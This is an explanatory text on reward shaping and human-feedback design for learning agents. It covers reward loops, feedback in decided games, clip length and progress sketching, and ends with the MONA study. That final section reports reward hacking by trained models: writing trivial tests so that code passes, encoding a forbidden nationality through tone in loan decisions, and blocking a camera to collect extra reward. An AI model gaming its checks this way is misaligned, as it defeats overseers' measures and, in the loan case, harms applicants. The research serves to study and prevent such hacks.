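A programmer can reward progress without creating profitable loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward F leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every state. If states closer to success have higher potentials, the agent gains reward for progress and loses it for moving away.

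The reason this works becomes clear when the extra rewards are added up. Over three steps, with Φ₀ to Φ₃ as the potentials of the four states, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). After T steps, only γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ remains. The first term is 0 if the episode ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks towards 0 if the task goes on forever with γ below 1. The total is then −Φ₀ whatever the agent does, so every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

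Klassen gives a simple example without discounting. An agent moves along a row of positions, loses 1 per step and gets 100 at the goal. If it gets 3 extra for each step forward, it gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it can gain 1 by going forward and back, and repeat this forever. If the potential instead rises by 3 at each position, the agent still gains 2 by stepping forward but loses 4 by stepping back. It then loses 2 by going forward and back, the same as without shaping.

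Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A rater's spontaneous praise rarely meets this condition. To produce +1 for each return at γ = 0.99, the potential has to be −100 throughout the rally, because 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. The potential has to be 0 after the rally, so the last shot earns an extra 0 + 100 = 100. If winning the point is worth 10, winning immediately earns 110 and an endless rally earns 100, so the agent prefers to win. The 100 makes up for the +1s that stop when the rally ends, so the agent must get it even if it loses the point. No rater would naturally praise a lost point 100 times as much as a successful return, and the correct amount depends on a discount factor that the rater probably doesn't know about.

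Potential-based reward also can't define the goal on its own, because it adds up to the same total for every policy. A far-sighted agent that received nothing else would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. When the rater is the only source of reward, some of the feedback has to reward the goal itself.

Choosing a useful potential takes knowledge of the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the potential as a way to put expert knowledge into the reward, and notes that a well-chosen one, such as the distance to the goal, made learning much faster in grid tasks. An attractive rally has no obvious equivalent of distance. In theory, V\*, the value of each state under the best policy, is an excellent choice for Φ, but a designer who knew V\* would already have solved most of the problem.

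### Praise as a message

Raters may leave loops in the reward because they don't expect the agent to add up their praise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two accounts of how teachers expect a learner to respond. In the first, the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible, which would give teachers a reason to avoid rewarding loops. In the second, the learner treats praise as information about whether an action was right. People trained virtual animals in two experiments, one with isolated actions and one with an animal that learned over time, and both supported the second account.

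In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Punishment between people seems to work similarly. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one.

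On this account, a rater who presses "good" after a return means that returning the ball was the right thing to do. Pressing it 20 times repeats the same message, but an agent that maximises reward treats it as 20 times as much reward. Raters in the grid experiment punished far-sighted robots, which shows that people can change their habits when an agent responds badly, but most raters still didn't remove the loops.

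### The same fault in comparisons

Comparisons can produce similar loops when an algorithm mistakes learned advantages for reward, the error that Knox and colleagues described in 2023. Exact advantages do no harm, because using them as reward is a case of potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential:

average of [r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)] = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

In 100 simulated grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, and fastest from exact advantages.

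However, errors in the learned advantages don't necessarily cancel around a loop. Without discounting, one loop with a positive total advantage is enough to stop the agent from ever finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared an agent that added up the learned advantages with one that chose the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the difference matched the researchers' prediction, which was based on the loop with the highest total advantage. Real raters would be less consistent, and their errors could be larger.

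Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state from every advantage in that state makes the best action worth exactly 0. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it in practice because it could change the goal if the raters had judged by partial return. A milder correction, already described for the undetermined constant, is to add zero-reward steps after the end of an episode. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

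Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem because the agent never adds up the learned numbers. According to the paper, developers of language models have in effect done this for conversations by treating each reply as a separate choice, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. That discount factor is hard to justify if the learned numbers are rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages.

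### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is for the rater to punish lost progress as much as they praise gains. If the agent gets +3 for pulling the opponent out of position, it should get −3 for letting the opponent recover. The rater has to notice moments when nothing dramatic happens and overcome the habit of praising more than punishing. Software could do part of this by asking the rater to score positions and using the change in score as the shaping reward. Without discounting, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so on a fixed scale the agent could not keep earning reward by repeating a loop. The goal would still need a separate reward, and the rater would have to judge how promising each position is.

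Treating feedback as an advantage, as COACH does, also prevents the agent from accumulating praise. But the rater has to know which action is better in each situation and update their feedback as the agent learns. If they continue to praise safe returns after the agent has learned to attack, COACH will make safe returns more likely again. The agent also learns a way of playing instead of a goal, so it has the same trouble as other short-sighted agents when circumstances change.

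If the task has its own reward, a designer can gradually reduce the weight of the human signal to zero. Suppose the game gives +10 for a winner and the rater gives +1 for each return, multiplied by a weight w. At γ = 0.99 per shot, an endless rally is worth 100w, which is more than an immediate winner until w falls below 0.1. If w falls steadily from 1 to 0, endless rallies remain the better choice for the first 90% of training, and the agent has only the last 10% to unlearn them. Reducing w faster leaves more time for unlearning but gives the agent less help early on. Once w reaches zero, the agent also gets no reward for attractive rallies, because that reward came only from the rater.

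## Feedback once the game is already won or lost

A rater who wants to avoid rewarding endless rallies could reward only the result of the game. The agent then gains nothing by prolonging a rally, but for long stretches of play the rater can teach it almost nothing. An agent leading 20–3, for example, is in a decided position, a state from which the outcome is almost certain whatever the agent does next. The rater's leverage is how much their feedback in a given state can change what the agent learns to do. It depends on the kind of feedback, and in a decided position it is close to zero for feedback about the result.

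### The same improvement at two scores

Suppose the agent wins each point with probability p, whatever happened in the points before. At 10–10, both players need 11 more points, so 21 more points always settle the game. The agent wins if it would take at least 11 of them:

chance of winning from 10–10 = sum over k from 11 to 21 of C(21, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²¹⁻ᵏ

C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of 21. At 20–3, the agent loses only if the opponent wins 18 points in a row:

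chance of winning from 20–3 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁸

Now suppose that good feedback raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a large improvement.

| Score (agent first) | Chance of winning at p = 0.5 | Chance of winning at p = 0.6 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 20–3 | 0.9999962 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000037 |
| 3–20 | 0.0000038 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

At 20–3, the improvement changes the result in fewer than 4 games in a million. If every practice game started from that score, the weaker agent would lose about one game in 262,000 and the stronger one about one in 15 million, so telling them apart by their results would take hundreds of thousands of games. From 10–10, a few dozen games would usually be enough. Being far behind is nearly as bad for learning. At 3–20, the improvement makes a win 27 times more likely, but the agent still wins only one game in 10,000.

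### Measuring how much a decision matters

Torrey and Taylor studied a related problem, in which a trained program teaches another program by telling it which action to take. The teacher can do this only a limited number of times, so it has to choose its moments. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, point out that games have calmer and tenser moments, and they measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

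I(s) = maximum over a of Q(s, a) − minimum over a of Q(s, a)

If every action leads to the same expected return, the gap is 0 and advice is useless.

In the example game, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, with no discounting, so an action's value is the agent's chance of winning the game after taking it. Suppose also that the players are even, and that the agent's best action wins the current point and its worst action loses it. At 10–10, the best action leads to 11–10 and the worst to 10–11, so their values differ by 0.588 − 0.412 = 0.176. At 20–3, the best action wins the game, and the worst leaves the agent at 20–4 with a 0.9999924 chance of winning. The difference is 0.0000076, about 23,000 times smaller than at 10–10.

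For any score, if the agent needs a more points and the opponent needs b, the gap is

I = C(a + b − 2, a − 1) / 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻²

This is also the probability that the current point will turn out to decide the game.

| Score | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| 0–0 | 0.125 |
| 10–10 | 0.176 |
| 15–10 | 0.092 |
| 20–10 | 0.001 |
| 20–3 | 0.0000076 |
| 20–20 | 1 |

A five-point lead only halves the gap, so a rater doesn't need to worry about every uneven score. Most shots also matter less than the table's figures, because few of them decide a point outright. An attack on the earlier high ball was 25 percentage points more likely to win the point than a safe return, so the gap between those two shots is a quarter of the table's figure, or 0.044 at 10–10.

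Torrey and Taylor tested the measure on the maze game Pac-Man. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, students learned significantly faster if the teacher saved its advice for important states than if it gave it all at the start. For the more capable type of student, advice at the start was no better than none. In some pairings of teacher and student, the advantage of saving advice was not significant, and the researchers tried ten thresholds for "important" and reported the best one.

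Students learned even faster when the teacher gave advice only in important states where the student was about to make a mistake. The gap measures how much the choice of action matters, but not whether the agent already knows what to do. At 20–20, an agent that already attacks every high ball learns little from being told to attack. The gap also depends on the worst action, even if the agent would never choose it.

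A human rater has no table of action values, and the action values an agent estimates while it is still learning are unreliable. In the paddle game, the score can roughly substitute for them. But this experiment concerns programs that recommend actions, and a person who gives reward after an action may not have the same effect.

### What happens to each kind of feedback

If the agent is rewarded only for the result, then once the score reaches 20–3, almost any way of playing the last points earns the same reward. An agent that knows the score already expects to win, so it learns almost nothing about its latest shots from winning. If the software hides the score, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, the agent cannot tell that the game was already won. It may then give a careless shot at 20–3 as much credit for the victory as a good one at 10–10. This extra credit averages out over many games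 because good and bad shots at 20–3 receive it equally, but it adds noise and slows learning.

Comparisons can go wrong in a more harmful way when raters judge the result of the game. Suppose the agent wins two games, and a clip from one shows it hitting a steep winning shot while a clip from the other shows it missing an easy ball. A rater may call the clips equal because the agent wins both games. The reward model fits a tie best by giving both clips the same total reward, so this label teaches it that the miss was as good as the winning shot.

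A tie is sometimes the right label. Christiano and colleagues report that in Atari games with rare rewards, it was fairly common for neither clip in a pair to contain any reward, and their program then labelled the pair a tie. They found that ties still provide significant information if they aren't too common. But the clips in those pairs were equal by the program's standard, while the clips in the example above are equal only in their effect on the result.

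A rater may also prefer the clip with the better score to the clip with the better play. Suppose each pair contains one good shot and one careless shot, and the rater follows the play in 70% of pairs and the score in the other 30%. If the score is unrelated to how well the agent plays, the good shot wins half of that 30%, so 85% of the labels favour it. If the agent gets careless when it is ahead, the careless shot usually comes from the clip with the better score. If it always does, only 70% of the labels favour the good shot, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of 0.85 instead of 1.73. If the rater then followed the score in more than half of the pairs, the model would learn to give careless shots the higher reward.

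In 2017, Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by telling raters to judge only the clip itself, even if one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. They also told raters to treat a clip that started after the agent had died as average play. They did not test how well raters followed these rules.

Live reward keeps more of its influence on what the agent learns, even after the result is decided. If the rater presses "good" for an attractive attack at 20–3, the agent learns to attack that way, which is just as useful at 10–10 because the ball moves the same way at any score.

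A rater may press "good" during a dull exchange because the agent is 17 points ahead, and both TAMER and COACH would then make the agent's latest movements more likely. If the praise is unrelated to the agent's choices, these changes cancel on average over many presses, but a rater may give only a few dozen in a session. Similarly, blame given because the agent is losing 3–20 can discourage a good return.

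### Go programs that stop trying

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from a reward that depended on whether it won or lost, not by how much. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) note in *SAI* that AlphaGo is known to make suboptimal moves near the end of games, and they attribute this to the win-or-lose reward.

Their own program, SAI, models the chance of winning as an S-shaped curve:

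chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead in points, x is any bonus points the player receives, and β is how certain the lead is. Suppose β is 1, there is no bonus, and a careless move costs two points. In an even position, the move lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 12%. With a lead of ten points, it lowers the chance from 99.995% to 99.966%. A program that chooses moves only by their chance of winning gains little by avoiding this one, and a small error in its estimates can hide the difference.

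Such a move is a mistake only if the designer wants good play as well as a win, as the rater in the example does.

The losing side has the same difficulty. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf describes AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, in which it played well until its chance of winning dropped and then played moves that made no sense. Several were threats that Lee could easily answer, and AlphaGo lost points or future opportunities by playing them.

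Go programs before AlphaGo had the same problem. They chose moves by playing out many partly random games and counting the wins. Baudiš (2011) found that this method often chose poor moves when one side was far ahead, and attributed this to a low signal-to-noise ratio. In the example game, if a program simulates 1,000 games from 20–3 between even players, there is only a 0.4% chance that the leader loses any of them, so nearly every action wins all of its simulated games.

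### Using the score as well as the result

KataGo, a later Go program, receives some reward for the score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the total as

reward = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final lead in points, x₀ is the lead the program expects before it starts considering its move, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 later. Because x₀ moves with the game, KataGo can still gain by improving on the expected score when it is far ahead or far behind.

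The arctangent levels off, which limits the value of very large margins. With c = 0.5 on a full-size board, the first two points above the expected lead add about 0.033, while going from 38 to 40 points above it adds about 0.006. The program therefore gains little from trying for an unlikely, very large win. The score term also cannot add or subtract more than 0.5, while the difference between winning and losing is 2.

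Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for games in which one player starts with an advantage. The paper doesn't measure the term's separate effect on playing strength, but it does test a related idea, having the network predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength in runs of about two days. Wu argues that the ownership of each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which can't be learned from a loss alone. This suggests that more detailed feedback helps credit assignment, but it doesn't show whether rewarding a larger margin helps.

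### People in lopsided chess games

People also play less accurately when one side is well ahead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, used four chess programs to analyse 726,120 positions from tournaments held between 2010 and 2012. They measured the error of each move as the difference in value between the program's top-rated move and the move played. The average error grew with either side's advantage, and it grew faster for players who were behind. In games between computers, the error barely changed for the side that was ahead. One likely reason is that chess programs value positions in fractions of a pawn, so an extra pawn still counts when the game is nearly won.

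The human pattern has two possible explanations. People may judge differences relative to the overall advantage, so that losing half a pawn seems less serious to someone who is five pawns ahead. Or they may sensibly take more risks when a mistake is less likely to change the result. To separate these explanations, Regan and colleagues looked at games in which one player was rated at least 150 points higher. With that gap, the players have equal chances when the weaker one is about a pawn ahead. If players were managing risk, they should make the fewest errors at that point, but they still made the fewest when material was even. This favours the first explanation, although the researchers describe the test as partial.

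If raters perceive play as the chess players did, they may overlook a poor shot at 20–3 that they would criticise at 10–10. But the chess players were choosing their own moves rather than rating someone else's.

None of these studies directly tests whether agents learn less from human reward once a game is decided. The evidence from Go and chess is only an analogy, because the Go programs learned from an automatic result and the chess players weren't training an agent. Christiano and colleagues did use human raters, but they did not compare labels from close and lopsided games. A direct test would be to show raters the same rallies with different scores on the screen, then compare their answers and the agents trained on them.

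### Remedies and their side effects

**Restarting from balanced positions.** A simulator can reset the score to 10–10 whenever one side gets far ahead. Go programs do something similar by changing the komi, the bonus points given to the player who moves second. While the Go program SAI was training, every position had a 2% chance of becoming the start of a new game, with the komi set so that the program rated the position even. In earlier tests on a small board, Morandin and colleagues could not get accurate estimates of the lead without these extra games.

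An agent that always restarts from even scores gets no practice at holding a lead or recovering from a deficit. Restarting also requires a simulator that can load a chosen state. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they had such a simulator, partly because most randomly chosen states in a complex task could never occur in real play. In the paddle game, changing only the score is safe because the score doesn't affect the ball.

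Ending decided games early saves playing time and the rater's attention, but it relies on a good estimate of who will win. Suppose the software stops a game when the trailing player's chance of winning falls below 5%. If it assumes the players are even, it will stop at 20–16, where it estimates a 3% chance. But if the trailing player wins 60% of points, the chance is 8%, so the software would stop some games that are still undecided. Stopping early also makes the length of a game depend on the agent's play, which brings back the problem of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

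If the losing side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo's training continues the game but spends less computing on each move and records fewer positions. At an estimated chance of 1%, it records a position with 28% of the usual probability, and that share never falls below 10%. Wu found that playing on took only slightly more computing than resigning and gave less biased data. A team collecting comparisons could sample clips in the same way, so that raters see a little play from decided games.

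Judging each rally as its own episode makes winning a point worth as much at 20–3 as at 10–10. In the simple model above, where one point doesn't affect the next, playing each point as well as possible also gives the best chance of winning the game. This fails when points affect each other, for instance if a robot's battery runs down and it should save energy for close games. The agent also can't learn to vary its style with the score, even if the rater wants it to.

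A reward for the final difference in points makes every point count, but it can favour a style that wins less often. Suppose one style wins 60% of games by 2 points and loses the rest by 8, for an average margin of −2. Another wins 45% of games by 6 points and loses the rest by 2, for an average of +1.6. An agent rewarded only for the margin would choose the second style and lose more games. If the reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus a small amount per point of margin, the agent prefers the first style as long as that amount is below about 0.083.

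Morandin and colleagues also expect a reward based on the score to make training unstable in Go, because a single point can change the winner. Potential-based shaping would avoid changing the goal, but if the potential were the chance of winning, feedback would still have little influence at a score of 20–3, because that chance hardly changes.

Pairing clips with similar starting scores stops raters from choosing a clip just because the agent was further ahead in it. Random pairing can create many mismatched pairs. If a quarter of all clips come from decided games, about 38% of random pairs contain one clip from a decided game and one from an open game, while only 6% contain two from decided games. In a budget of 900 comparisons, about 338 pairs would be mixed.

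Matching scores doesn't give the result any more influence at 20–3, so raters still need instructions to judge the play. It also rules out direct comparisons between play in close games and play in lopsided ones, just as Pref-GUIDE's five-second windows rule out some comparisons. Hiding the score from the rater avoids this restriction and is easy in the paddle game. It is a poor choice only if the rater wants the agent to play differently when ahead.

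## Judging behaviour that takes a long time to unfold

A clip of one or two seconds leaves out everything that happens after it and, apart from the score, nearly everything that happened before. Hiding the score removes that context too. An agent that hits the ball every two seconds plays at most one shot in a 25-step clip. Suppose it plans to send three soft returns to the left, draw the opponent over and then attack on the right, which takes about eight seconds. A rater who sees these shots in separate clips will judge the first three as timid and only the last as good, because no clip shows that the soft returns set up the attack.

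This is often harmless, because the rater only has to recognise the winning shot and the training algorithm can find out what led to it. It becomes a problem when raters mark down the soft returns that set up the winning shot. If the reward model learns −0.4 for each of three soft returns and +1 for the winning shot, the whole plan earns −0.2, so the agent does better by playing four neutral shots worth 0 each.

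Whether an agent has kept a promise is even harder to judge. Suppose the agent is playing a beginner and has told them that it won't attack until they have scored five points. A later clip shows the agent safely returning a high ball. The safe return keeps the promise, but it would be a missed chance if the agent hadn't made one. A person judging the clip can't tell which it is, even after watching the later points in the game.

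### What longer clips cost

Longer clips show raters more of the behaviour but slow down labelling. If a rater watches two two-minute clips side by side and answers instantly, an hour allows 30 comparisons, against about 900 with short clips. At that rate, collecting 5,500 labels, the number in the 2017 Atari runs, would take at least 183 hours. At 15 steps a second, each two-minute clip also contains 1,800 decisions, and the rater gives only a single judgement about all of them.

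Each label on longer clips also carries less information about any particular decision, because so much else differs between the clips. In an invented example, one clip contains a good decision worth 1 more than its counterpart in the other clip, every 25-step stretch adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rater always prefers the higher total. With one stretch per clip, the rater prefers the clip with the good decision 92% of the time. With two-minute clips, which have 72 stretches each, that falls to 57%. A handful of short comparisons would be enough to show that the decision was good, but the long ones would need about 220 labels, or more than seven hours of watching.

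Longer clips make sense only for qualities that short clips cannot show at all, because for other qualities they take more time to watch and provide the same information.

### When the reward depends on the past

Longer clips don't help if the reward model can't use what the rater saw. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed the reward depended only on the last four observations, which cover about a quarter of a second. Two moments with the same last four observations get the same reward, whatever came before. If a safe return is worth +1 after the promise and −1 without it, and both kinds of game are equally common, the model's best single estimate is 0. More labels won't change that, because the model's input doesn't contain the promise.

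The model needs a memory. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that a recurrent neural network could represent a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations. Such a network carries a summary h from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

rewardₜ = g(hₜ)

Here oₜ is the new observation, and training adjusts both f and g. If h retains information about the promise, the network can give a later safe return a different reward. The agent's policy also needs a memory, because an agent that has forgotten its promise can keep it only by chance.

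If the designer knows in advance what will matter, it is simpler to add it to the state. One extra input that is 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise would be enough here. But the designer has to think of promises beforehand, and part of the appeal of human feedback is that nobody has to list everything that matters.

### Comparing complete runs

Early work on learning from comparisons had people judge complete runs. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two teams that introduced the idea independently in 2011, one of them led by Akrour. In papers from 2012 and 2014, Akrour's team asked for preferences between whole trajectories, meaning everything the agent did from start to finish.

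Few labels were enough, because the reward had a simple form. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's team could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had written by hand:

reward of a run = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

In the example game, the features might be the number of attacking shots, the average length of a rally and the final margin. Each comparison of two complete games then helps to estimate three weights instead of the thousands of parameters in a neural network, so 30 labels an hour might be enough to make good progress. The approach fails if the features leave out what the rater likes about a rally.

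The tasks were also small, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time. Comparing whole runs must therefore have taken more than ten times as long as comparing short clips, or more than 30 to 50 seconds per comparison.

Complete runs are also hard to compare when the task is open-ended. Two games to 21 are easy to compare, but if one household robot spends five minutes laying a table and another spends them answering questions about the furniture, it isn't clear what "better" would mean. Giving both robots the same starting point and instructions helps at first, but their runs soon diverge.

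### Drawing a curve of progress

A rater can judge how progress changes within a single run instead of comparing different runs. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, did this with a robot arm that had to lift objects, stack them and pick up a cloth. The rater moves back and forth through a video of up to 20 seconds and draws a curve between 0 and 1 showing how close the robot is to finishing. Raters use the top of the scale only for moments when the task is complete. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

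Raters largely agreed on which moments in a video were better, but often not on the scale. One person's curve might rise from 0.2 to 0.5 as the robot grips a block, and another's from 0.4 to 0.9. Cabi and colleagues therefore didn't train the reward model to reproduce the curve. They took two frames from the same video, and if the curve put one more than 0.2 above the other, the model had to rank them the same way with a gap of at least 0.1:

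loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

If the model gives the worse frame 0.50 and the better one 0.55, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to 0 once the gap reaches 0.1. A second term, with ten times the weight, pushes the reward above 0.9 for frames that the rater marked as successful and below 0.7 for the others. This term holds all the videos to a common standard, which ranking frames within each video could not do.

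For the stacking task, raters sketched 1,201 videos, about 20 hours of work at 200 frames a minute. The reward model then labelled 193 hours of stored robot experience, most of it from other tasks or from random movements, and the agent learned from these recordings without moving the robot. People then ran the agent and sketched the videos in which it had found undeserved reward. Two or three rounds of this were usually enough.

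The final agent lifted a green block in 80% of attempts and stacked it on a red one in 60%. With green objects it had never seen in training, it succeeded in 50% and 40%. Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a difference of 20 percentage points may represent only two attempts. The recycled data had a much larger effect. Agents that learned only from recordings of their own task almost never succeeded, so the reward model's labels on unrelated recordings must have been useful.

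In a separate test, a robot learned to plug in a USB stick while a person kept correcting its reward model. Starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, it passed 80% success within eight hours. The person added about 65 sketches during that time. The team repeated the experiment three times.

Sketching covers a whole attempt, but the reward model in the lifting and stacking tasks had no memory. It could work without memory because progress in stacking is visible in a single moment, for example from whether the block is in the gripper. Cabi and colleagues say that sketching doesn't suit tasks in which speed matters or the movement repeats, such as walking. A rally also repeats, and a rater would struggle to say whether the fourth exchange of shots is further along than the third.

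The robot also received its progress score as reward at every step. This is harmless if each attempt lasts a fixed time, because a finished stack keeps earning the highest reward. In the paddle game, where a rally stops when someone scores, the same kind of reward could again lead the agent to prolong the rally endlessly.

### Marking progress and mistakes

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked with longer and more varied behaviour. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a person and an agent share a simulated house for five minutes. The person gives the agent instructions to carry out or questions to answer. The agents had already learned the basics by imitating people.

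Raters watched recordings and clicked wherever the agent had made clear progress or a clear mistake. For example, when the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters made an average of 14 marks per episode. If they watched at normal speed, they would make 168 marks in an hour, compared with 12 answers from side-by-side comparisons of whole episodes. The complete data set had about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

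Abramson and colleagues treat each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the later one. Their reward model gives every moment a utility, based on everything up to that point, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two utilities into the probability that the rater prefers the later moment. If the utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the roll and 1.2 afterwards, the model predicts a positive mark with probability 0.73. Training skips pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. The network includes an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, so it can retain information about the instruction and what the agent has done about it.

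The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rewardₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Picking up the roll gives the agent a reward of 1.0, and if dropping it returns the utility to 0.2, the agent loses that 1.0. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change these rewards, so it doesn't matter here that ordinary comparisons don't determine the constant. The agent can still gain reward by repeatedly picking something up and putting it down if the model wrongly raises the utility each time. This is possible because the utility depends on the history and not just on where things are.

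In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, significantly more than for an agent that had only imitated people. The paper gives this as 92% of the human success rate in one place and 93% in another. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the additional training roughly doubled the success rate. Gains on questions were smaller. The team also repeated the cycle twice for building towers, and the second agent scored better than people at this.

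Marks thus worked well in five-minute episodes, but people gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode, so a typical task lasted less than a minute and a half. Abramson and colleagues warn that their method may not suit longer goals. Raters tend to mark what is easy to judge at the time, and every mark counts equally. An agent may then avoid a step that usually earns a negative mark, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a rater might mark each of the three soft returns from the start of this section as a mistake before seeing the attack.

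### Judging an action before its consequences arrive

Sketches and marks both work only if the rater can watch the behaviour to its end. An agent that chose which trees to plant would need decades to produce one finished example. Training it sooner requires someone to predict the results. One solution, which TAMER already uses, is for the rater to reward an action for the consequences they expect from it.

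A rater who judges behaviour before its results are known has to predict those results and decide how good they would be. If some results arrive quickly enough to use in training, the rater can see them before answering and only has to predict the rest. Comparing two possible actions may also be easier than scoring each one. Suppose a rater puts the chance of winning a match at 60% after one shot and 62% after another. If each estimate could be off by 10 points, the difference means little. The rater may be more reliable when asked directly which shot is better, because whatever they have misjudged about the match affects both shots equally.

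As with TAMER, the drawback is that a shot that helps for reasons the rater can't see gets no reward, even if the agent could have discovered its value by trial and error. The rater could instead approve shots that have worked before, even without knowing why they worked. That would recover some of the lost skill, but the agent could also get approval for shots that only seemed to work.

### MONA

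In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) see this limit as a safety feature. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and they focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. They name Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as an earlier idea with a similar aim.

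An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises

reward now + expected total of later rewards

A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, with all the foresight coming from the rater.

Suppose the example agent has four possible shots, one of which triggers a software fault that makes later points count several times. The figures are invented, and there is no discounting.

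| Shot | Reward now | Reward later | Rater's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull the opponent wide | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** |
| Odd shot that begins a brilliant new tactic | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Odd shot that triggers the scoring fault | 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** | 0 |

The ordinary agent exploits the fault. The MONA agent doesn't, even though the rater doesn't know about the fault, because the rater sees no reason to approve of the odd shot. For the same reason, the MONA agent never learns the brilliant tactic.

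### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three tasks, giving both the same feedback at each step. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, and the first model earned reward for each test its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

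The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed doubts about an English applicant with identical finances, then rejected the English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

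In the third task, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earned 1 and each step subtracted 0.01, so the trick increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent did not. In this task, the approval came from a formula based on the intended behaviour. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead made up for this, and even with large errors, there was some planning distance at which it did well without using the trick.

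These experiments clearly show that the choice of training method can cause or prevent a hack. They provide little evidence about people, because every approval came from a language model or a formula. The two tasks with language models also had only two steps each.

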